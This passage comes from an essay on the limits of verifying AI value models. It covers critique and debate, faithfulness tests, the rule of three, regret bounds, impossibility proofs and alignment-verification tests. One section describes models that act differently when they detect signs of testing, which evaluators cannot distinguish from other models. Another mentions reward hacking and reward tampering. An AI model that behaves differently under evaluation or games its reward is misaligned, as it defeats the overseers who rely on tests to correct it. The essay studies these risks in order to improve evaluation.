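However, the researchers scored a critique by its similarity to one written by a person, and human preferences also determined which verdict was correct. A good critique that argued for the answer people didn't prefer would rarely have matched. The researchers also tested whether language models could recognise sound critiques without a human one for comparison. On 49 examples, removing the human critique lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 92% to 73% and GPT-5 mini's from 86% to 49%. The sample is small,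 but this version of the task is closer to what a developer faces when nobody has judged the option.

Models' reasons can still reveal differences that their verdicts don't. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke human explanations into points and counted how many of them 19 models also gave. Even the best models gave only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models preferred the answer that kept to the limit. o3 found that the other answer broke the limit, while o3-mini praised its preferred answer for stating that it was under 100 characters. o3-mini's reason would lead to the wrong choice on a new pair in which an answer falsely claimed to be short enough.

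Training on reasons seems to improve verdicts too. Sun and colleagues trained two models on data selected for correct verdicts and good reasons, and two others on data selected for correct verdicts alone. The first two were 2.7 to 3.7 points more accurate on two benchmarks outside the training data.

These tasks mostly have flaws that somebody can point to, such as a broken word limit or a bug in a program, but moral reasons are less decisive. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models to judge 500 moral scenarios and, for some of them, to choose the principles behind their verdicts. The strongest models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. In everyday cases of wrongdoing, the average overlap between a person's principles and a model's was 0.35, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means nothing in common. Two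 people overlapped only a little more, at 0.42, so there was no single human set of reasons for the models to match. The strongest models overlapped far more with one another, at 0.69, which suggests that checking one model's reasons with another might miss omissions they share.

*MOREBENCH* reports the hardest result for this approach, from a check of its own criteria. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion and another group wrote it for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. This is a success for a benchmark meant to assess reasoning without favouring a side, but it also means that a high score doesn't indicate which side is right. Perhaps both conclusions are defensible in many of these dilemmas, but if one is correct, experts argued equally well for the other by these criteria.

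### Arguments that readers can't follow

Good criteria are little help if the reader can't tell whether an argument meets them. A reader can parse every sentence of an argument about consent in a hive-mind without clearly understanding what it means. For options beyond human judgment, the argument may need concepts that no reader has.

A model could explain the missing concepts first. This works when those concepts can be built from familiar ones, but it makes the argument longer. If a reader checks each step correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of checking a 50-step argument without a mistake is about 36% (0.98^50). When no explanation works, the model has to use an analogy, and people's conclusions may depend on which analogy it picks, as Armstrong noted about the teddies.

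*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human error in its guarantees, which depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But a reader who lacks a concept will probably make the same mistake in every check, so adding checks would help much less than this calculation suggests.

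### Debate and critique

Readers may judge stated reasons better with help from AI. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In critique, one system looks for flaws in another's answer. Both methods rely on the hope that a flaw is easier to recognise once pointed out than to find alone.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews earlier experiments that found judges less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring up.

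*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, accuracy showed no detectable change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. When weaker AI models judged the debates, the effect on their accuracy ranged from a significant improvement to a decline.

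Debate may also become less effective when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

The human experiment could measure accuracy because its questions had correct answers. In a debate about the new option in the contentment example, the opponent could find the page where the 200-page proposal takes away people's control over their lives, and the judge would then know that s = 0. This is an improvement, because the judge might never have found that page alone. The debaters would then argue over whether contentment is all that matters, and the judge would still have to set w.

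### Reasons depend on the description

A model can reason well about a bad description. According to an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by bringing in a plucked chicken. Anyone in the room could see it was a chicken, but someone who only hears about the scene depends on whoever describes it.

A prompt to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, retold the scene without mentioning a bird. A scientist has defined humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that this one is not a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. A second listener disagrees, and Claude sided with him. It pointed out that size, complexion and intelligence aren't in the definition, and that any definition excluding small, pale or slow people would be wrong. Claude also mentioned the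 resemblance to the story about Plato and suggested that the objector should have used a plucked bird, but it didn't consider that the small, pale fellow might be one.

The prompt was deliberately misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person, and many human readers would have made the same mistake. It is only one prompt, but it shows that reasons can be relevant and valid while the verdict is wrong. A reader given the same description would probably approve the reasons. The coverage check by Sun and colleagues wouldn't necessarily help either, because the model that lists the important issues works from the same text.

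Here the description leaves out the most important fact, whereas the distractor tests add irrelevant details to an accurate description. One can make slavery sound benign by describing the food and housing without mentioning that nobody is allowed to leave. So whoever writes the description makes part of the moral judgment before the reasoning starts.

Evaluators can guard against this by having several people describe the option independently, including someone who opposes it, and by consulting the original documents or the people affected. They can also give a model an incomplete description and see whether it asks for the missing information. For unprecedented options, though, nobody may know which facts are missing, and an AI system may have written the only description.

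### Citing self-direction while scoring contentment

Model A in the contentment example scores only contentment, but it could easily learn to cite self-direction as a reason. Since c = s in every judged option, every high-scoring one also gives people a lot of control over their lives. If human raters like reasons that mention this, the model will learn to mention it in training, and its scores will still equal c. Its reasons would be true, relevant and consistent with its verdicts on all the judged options.

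A careful reader might notice the problem with the new option. If the model's explanation includes the claim that people keep control of their lives, that claim is false. If the explanation includes that they lose control but the score is still 10, the reasons conflict with the verdict. To notice either error, the reader must know that s = 0.

A better test, which *Position* (2026) describes as a way to measure faithfulness, is to edit the feature that the model called decisive and see whether the verdict changes as the reasons implied. Suppose all three models reject an option with c = 4 and s = 2 in favour of the status quo, which they score 6, and all three give the loss of self-direction as the decisive reason. The researchers then raise s to 9:

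| Value model | c = 4, s = 2 | c = 4, s = 9 | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (contentment only) | 4 | 4 | No |
| B (self-direction only) | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| C (equal weights) | 3 | 6.5 | Yes |

Model A's stated reason was false, and we can tell without anyone judging either option. The size of the score change matters as well as its direction. A model that puts 95% of the weight on contentment would raise its score from 3.9 to 4.25, which is the right direction, but it would still reject the option, so self-direction wasn't decisive.

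Models B and C both pass the test, but for an option with c = 10 and s = 3, Model B gives a score of 3 and Model C gives 6.5. Even if each model's stated reasons accurately described how it scored the option, a reader who understood those reasons perfectly couldn't tell from them which model is right.

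## Whether finite testing can certify verdicts beyond all tested cases

Raising self-direction in one option can expose a false reason, but this check, like all the others, covers only a finite number of cases, while a value model will score any option it receives. Certifying the model would mean guaranteeing, absolutely or with a stated probability, that its verdicts throughout a region are correct. Whether tests can provide that guarantee depends on how the tester chose them and what the tester can safely assume about the untested options.

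### What a clean test record guarantees

Suppose a value model gives wrong verdicts on a fraction p of some kind of option. If a tester draws n options of that kind independently, the chance that the model passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.1%.

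Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit after 3,000 clean tests rises to about 0.15%. These are upper limits rather than estimates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

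*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who reports that no harm occurred should also explain how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same applies to value models, because if judges overlook half of the wrong verdicts, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The tests must also be independent. A set of 3,000 items made by rewording 30 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would lower the limit only to about 10%. A developer who corrects the model after each failure and repeats the same tests will eventually see no failures, whatever the failure rate on other options.

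### Regions the tests never sample

The limit applies only to options drawn in the same way as the tests. Drug researchers can also apply the rule to subgroups, such as one age group, by counting only the people in that subgroup. Doing this for a value model that has passed 3,000 tests might give the following:

| Kind of option | Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,900 | 0.1% |
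| Unfamiliar but describable | 100 | 3% |
| Beyond human judgment | 0 | 100% |

Three million more tests on ordinary options would leave the last row at 100%, and the tester can't fill that row because of the conceivability ceiling.

*Missing data as data* uses burglaries to explain when an absence of reports is informative. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglaries must at least be rare, because few residents remain who could report one. The same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. The number of options a value model could judge is unlimited, so a test set can never cover nearly all of them. A random sample can make up for this, but only if every kind of option that matters can appear in it.

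### A feature that is zero in every judged option

Assumptions about how value depends on features can extend a guarantee much further. In the contentment example, suppose the correct score is a weighted sum of contentment and self-direction, w_c × c + w_s × s. Judges give the status quo (c = 6, s = 6) a score of 6 and an option with c = 8 and s = 5 a score of 6.5. Then

6w_c + 6w_s = 6

8w_c + 5w_s = 6.5

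The only solution is w_c = w_s = 0.5. The two judgments determine both weights and therefore the correct score of every combination of c and s, including 5 for the option with full contentment and no self-direction. The two judged options must be independent, meaning neither is a multiple of the other, so two options with c = s wouldn't be enough.

Now add a feature z, which is 0 in every judged option and 1 in some new ones:

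score = w_c × c + w_s × s + w_z × z

Every judged option has z = 0, so the term w_z × z is always 0 and the judgments fit any value of w_z. An option with c = s = 10 and z = 1 has a correct score of 10 + w_z, which is 10 if z doesn't matter, 15 if w_z = 5 and −90 if w_z = −100. More tests with z = 0 can't narrow this range. An ensemble can't either, since its members may all make the same error about z.

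A developer could set w_z to 0 because simpler models are usually better. That is often sensible, but it assumes that z doesn't matter. Many people would reject that assumption if z records whether a plan turns people into uploads.

The guarantee is weaker if the tester replaces the weighted sum with the weaker assumption that moving an option one point in any direction changes its correct score by at most one point. The nearest option with c = s scores 5 and is 7.1 points from the option with c = 10 and s = 0, so the correct score of the latter could be anywhere from −2.1 to 12.1, which covers the whole scale. To prove that this new option is worse than the status quo, which scores 6, the tester would need a judged option that scores 5 and is less than one point away from the new one.

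### Accurate scores and bad choices

Tests often measure a model's average error, but people use the model to choose between options. The regret of a choice is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. Suppose a model's average error over its training data is ε, and each available option makes up at least a fraction p of that data. If an AI system chooses the option with the highest score, then

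regret ≤ ε/p

The system chooses wrongly only if its errors on the best option and the chosen one add up to at least the regret. Each error adds at least p times its size to the average error, so their total, and therefore the regret, is at most ε/p.

For a fixed set of training data, a low enough average error therefore guarantees good choices among the options in that data. But no error above zero is low enough for all possible training data, because p can be as small as you like. Suppose Model B is right, and the new option, with c = 10 and s = 0, appears once in 10,000 training examples, with c = s in all the others. Model A overrates the new option by 10 points, so its average error is only 0.001 points. Yet a system that uses Model A will choose the new option over the status quo, with a regret of 6 points. If the new option never appears in the data, p is 0 and there is no guarantee.

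Training a system to score highly makes such choices more likely. Großmann cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that maximising an imperfect reward can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. A slightly inaccurate model may not lead to bad choices, but a developer can't rule them out from average accuracy alone.

### Models that respond to signs of a test

The rule of three also assumes that a model treats an option in a test as it would treat the same option in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result for models that may not. It has three assumptions:

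1. The tester observes a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on signs of being tested.
3. At least two possible models behave identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere.

Then no test of behaviour under those conditions can distinguish those two models. This follows almost directly from the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result. The result doesn't show that any particular model changes its behaviour when tested. Tests still provide evidence about how a model behaves in the conditions they cover.

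The change doesn't have to be deliberate. A value model trained on short, tidy scenarios like those researchers write may score a 200-page proposal differently because of its format. During the test, nobody could distinguish this model from one that avoids detection on purpose, so the theorem applies to both.

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Santos-Grueiro proves that the amount of information a model has about whether it is being tested limits how much its average behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If it has none, its average behaviour must be the same in both. This is a good reason to use real proposals as test items. But people can't score a test on an option beyond human judgment, so the content of such an option could be enough to distinguish real use from a test.

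### Limits on verification procedures

A developer could try to prove that a model behaves correctly on all options instead of sampling them. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for doing this can be sound, complete and tractable all at once when the range of inputs is unlimited. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete procedure never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable procedure runs in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

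The argument that a sound and complete procedure would be intractable rests on older results. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any general method will take impractically long on some networks. For systems that can run any computer program, Agarwal uses Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Agarwal acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly cover deployed language models, because their memory and numerical precision are finite.

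Agarwal argues that finite tests provide too little information for a sound and tractable procedure to be complete. The assumption is that for any finite set of tests, some aligned system and some misaligned system respond identically to all of them. A sound tester can't certify the misaligned system, so it must reject the aligned one too.

For example, suppose a model accepts any input x between 0 and 1 that is greater than its threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. If n tests divide the range from 0 to 1, at least one gap is 1/(n + 1) wide or more. When the boundary between aligned and misaligned models lies in the middle of that gap, the tester has to reject all the aligned models in half of it, a stretch at least 1/[2(n + 1)] wide. With nine tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, that stretch is 0.05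 wide and contains every aligned model.

This depends on a badly placed boundary and on a tester who sees only outputs. A tester who knows that the boundary is at 0.05 can test that one input, and a model that accepts it is aligned. Knowing the boundary corresponds to knowing which verdicts are correct, which developers don't know for unjudged options. A tester who can read θ needs no tests. Reading θ corresponds to inspecting a value model's weights, which is sometimes possible.

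In Agarwal's experiment, a verifier used a small network's weights to certify its output at infinitely many points without testing them one by one. The network was trained to output at least 0.5 for every point in a square. Using interval bounds, the verifier passed whole ranges of inputs through the network and calculated limits on the output. It certified 49% of the square but not the next size tested, 64%. The network was only 95% accurate, so it may really have broken the rule somewhere in the rest.

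A developer who gives up one of the three properties can keep the other two:

| Property given up | What the developer can still get | What a value model would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | An exact check of a moderately sized network over a limited range, which may take exponentially long | A written rule for the correct verdict on every option in the range |
| Completeness | A guarantee for a limited region, for example from interval bounds | The same rule, and a region that includes the options that matter |
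| Soundness | A limit on the probability of certifying a bad model, based on test samples | People who can judge the samples |

Faster computers wouldn't provide anything in the last column. An engineer can specify that an output must be at least 0.5, but nobody can write down the correct verdict on every way of organising a society.

### Results about every possible program

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), makes a broader case against certification. Besides Rice's theorem, it uses Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. An AI system might therefore be safe even though its safety can't be proved in the chosen formal system.

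Even though real computers are finite, no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita draws this conclusion from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. An algorithm can settle the question for one fixed finite machine by checking every state, though this may take far too long. The preprint also discusses a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI systems that are guaranteed to halt, which would make them decidable. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this certifies one machine at a time. If the system rewrites itself, the developer needs a new certificate, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the change.

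The objection matters less for a value model that stays the same between updates, because its developers could check each new version before using it, if they had a feasible way to do so.

These computational results concern worst cases. They rule out one efficient procedure that works for every system, but verifying a particular system may still be possible. Programmers can prove that a given sorting program always returns an ordered list, even though no algorithm can check this for every program. Großmann likewise accepts that restricted systems may be easy to verify, though he considers worst-case analysis appropriate when someone wants a general guarantee. The regret limit also describes what could go wrong, but not how often models with low error choose badly.

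The argument about z holds even for one of the simplest possible value models, a sum with three weights. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because no human has judged any option with z = 1.

### Short tests that verify values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design something like a driving test, in which a few questions show whether a robot's values match a person's. They count a robot as aligned in an environment if its behaviour earns as much reward there as any behaviour could, according to the person's own reward function. They prove that an exact test is possible under these conditions:

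- The robot is rational, so it always chooses what is best under its own reward function.
- The robot's and the person's rewards are both weighted sums of the same known features.
- The person knows their own weights.

The tester asks for the robot's reward in a few states of the environment. The tester needs as many questions as there are independent combinations of features, which is never more than the number of features. The answers fix the robot's weights, and the tester can then calculate whether every plan that is best for the robot is also best for the person. In the contentment example, two questions would be enough.

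Comparisons sometimes work too. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid island earns 50 points for reaching a green square, loses 1 for each white square and loses 50 for each blue water square. The tester asks whether the robot would rather go to the green square than visit more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. A rational robot that answers both correctly is aligned everywhere on the island, including on routes the tester didn't ask about.

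A second theorem doesn't require weighted sums. It shows that a tester can use two test environments to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments, which may differ in the available actions, their effects, the starting point and how much the future counts. All of the environments must have the same states and the same reward function. The tester must also be able to build the test environments and read the robot's choice in every state of each, so two tests can provide a great deal of information.

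These certificates cover untested situations, and they show that the negative results also depend on assumptions. Agarwal assumes that two systems can pass the same tests and still differ in alignment. Under the conditions of Brown and colleagues' first theorem, the tester can choose questions that rule this out.

The conditions are harder to meet outside a grid. A language model that changes its verdict when somebody rewords the question isn't rational in the required sense. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues created tests from preferences instead of known weights. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of those tests used only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

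A tester could have a value model score an option with z = 1 and calculate the model's w_z from the score, even if no one has judged such an option. But the tester couldn't check that weight against the person's own, which nobody knows. Brown and colleagues suggest that robots could detect when their features fail to explain what people say and ask what is missing. That would work for a neglected feature that affects people's judgments, but if z has been 0 in every judged option, it has left nothing unexplained for the robot to detect.

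### Guarantees for new questions and new subjects

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, don't need known features. They trained a language model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, and proved a lower limit on its accuracy on new questions from the same source. Leaving out a factor that approaches 1 as the model answers each training question more times, the limit is

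accuracy on new questions ≥ accuracy on training questions − √{[C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / 2m}

Here m is the number of training questions, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is the number of bits needed to record the changes that training made to the model. A short record can't contain many memorised answers, so good results with a small C are more likely to carry over to new questions. This is a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

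With 10,000 training questions and δ = 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is 6.4 percentage points below the measured accuracy if the record is 100 bits long. If the record is 10,000 bits long, the gap is 59 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless. Zhu and colleagues therefore compressed the changes by a factor of 14,796 on average, while keeping 84% to 97% of the original performance. In four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy of a model with four billion parameters was within 6% to 11% of its measured accuracy, whereas older methods usually guarantee nothing for models of that size.

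Zhu and colleagues prove a separate bound for a new subject. The developer needs a fresh sample of m′ questions from that subject, and must have chosen the model without looking at them. The guaranteed accuracy is roughly the accuracy on this sample minus √[ln(2/δ) / 2m′], which is 4.3 points for 1,000 questions. The bound assumes that the checking program still works in the new subject. This is reasonable for code, since a computer can test a kind of program that nobody has written before.

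For a value model, the equivalent of the checking program is a person who can recognise a correct verdict. The bound therefore applies to ordinary options and to new ones that people can judge from a description. For options beyond human judgment, the developer has neither a suitable sample nor a way to score one.

### The comparison with induction

One reply is that this gap isn't special to value models. David Hume argued that no number of past observations logically guarantees the next one. An engineer who has tested steel at many temperatures can't prove how it will behave at a colder one, where some unknown property, like z, might begin to matter. People rely on such predictions all the time, so it would be unfair to reject a value model only because its developer can't prove more than the engineer can.

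This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but later events will test the engineer's prediction. If the steel becomes brittle in the cold, a beam cracks and engineers correct their theory. A value model's mistake may never produce an event like that. The exception is when "correct" just means what people would say on seeing the option, since researchers can often ask them later. In the contentment example, the town's residents report full contentment whether Model A or Model B is right.

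Some scientific predictions can't be tested later either. General relativity makes definite predictions about the inside of a black hole, but nobody who went in could report back. Physicists still have some reason to trust these predictions, because the theory has passed precise tests elsewhere that it could easily have failed. The lack of later tests therefore weakens the case for an extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it. Value models are in a worse position mainly because nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of how human values extend to new features.

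### Assurance by construction

Armstrong hopes to develop such a theory and build AI systems on it. When a reader asked how anyone could verify that a system's actions meet its moral goals, he answered that the assurance would come "by construction and by design". He expects that developers with a good theory of generalisation, and an algorithm that implements it, could test and to some extent prove that the system extends human values at least as well as any person would. Designers can describe known failures, such as exploiting a flawed measure of success or tampering with a reward signal, so they could require the system to avoid them.

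Armstrong compares this with numerical integration, in which a computer calculates a path, such as a spacecraft's, in many small steps. Each step has a small local error, and these can add up to a large global error. He wants a method that limits the global error. Mathematicians can do this for a spacecraft because they know the equation of motion and can calculate how quickly two nearby paths move apart. Nobody has an equation like that for how values extend, so for now the comparison describes what a solution would have to achieve.

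His human-level standard has the advantage of not demanding perfection. Researchers could partly test whether a system meets it by giving people and the system the same unfamiliar cases. But people extend their values in different directions, like the two friends who disagree about mechanical bodies, and somebody has to decide who did it well. The standard also becomes very weak for options beyond human judgment, because if people can't extend their values there at all, a system could do as well as any person and still be badly wrong.

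Armstrong gave a longer list of reasons for confidence in a discussion under a post about Aligned AI, a company he co-founded. He said he would be confident in a method of value extrapolation if, for example:

- it worked wherever people could test it completely, such as running a school according to a list of moral principles;
- it worked on the testable parts of more complicated situations;
- researchers had models of how it behaves in extreme situations, with strong theoretical arguments that the models were correct;
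- researchers understood the theory much better than they do now;
- people who tried to break it had failed;
- researchers had looked inside the AI system in some places and found what they expected.

Another participant replied that safety researchers already aim for most of these conditions. Progress on the theoretical ones would be new, but the participant doubted it was feasible, because understanding value extrapolation seems about as hard as understanding machine generalisation as a whole. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel.

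The theoretical conditions are also the most important here, because all the others are forms of testing or inspection, which don't determine w_z unless z appears in a test or in the network's features. A theory could determine w_z without this if it implied something about features that nobody has judged, but researchers would then need a reason to believe that implication.

Armstrong's analogy is the moon landing. In 1968, NASA had not yet landed a crew on the moon, but it had solved related problems, such as reaching the moon and separating and reconnecting modules, and the laws of physics implied that the lander should work. Outsiders could also examine the plan by asking, for instance, what would happen if the lunar surface conducted electricity in an unusual way.

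This is a fair description of how people become confident about something new, but NASA had two advantages. Its physics had already passed many tests, and five uncrewed American probes had landed softly on the moon by early 1968, so engineers had some evidence about the surface itself, including the strength of the soil. A pilot study of a new way of living can't measure w_z.

### Certificates and support

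A developer can certify some properties of a value model with certainty. Anyone who reads Model C's weights can prove, without running any tests, that its score never falls when contentment or self-direction rises, even across infinitely many options. But to certify that the model's verdicts are correct, the developer would also need to know the correct verdicts, which always requires an assumption for options no human has judged.

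Certification under stated assumptions can still be useful. If only contentment (c) and self-direction (s) matter, and the correct score is a weighted sum of them, two judgments certify that the option with full contentment and no self-direction should score 5. People who reject that score then know which assumptions to question. The Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which Großmann discusses, likewise combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and its guarantees hold only if the world model and the specification are good enough. A certificate can't be more reliable than its assumptions. If there is a 20% chance that some unjudged feature matters enough to reverse a verdict, more tests on familiar options can't reduce that chance.

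Evidence can make a verdict more likely to be right without certifying it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, rather than as a summary of past successes. A test is severe if a model with a fault would probably fail it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to be right as wrong, and a correct model would pass a test 95% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model is right from 50% to 83% if a wrong model would pass 20% of the time, but only to 51% if a wrong model would pass 90% of the time.

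The most relevant severe tests would involve new features rather than new options. Researchers could withhold from training every judgment in which a known feature varies, then see whether the trained model still gives that feature the right weight. If a training method passed this test for 20 out of 20 features drawn at random from a large pool, its failure rate on that pool would be below 14% with 95% confidence, by the exact form of the rule of three. This would be much better evidence about z than any number of tests with z = 0. But researchers can build the pool only from features that people have recognised and judged, so applying the 14% limit to z requires assuming that z is no harder to get right than those features.
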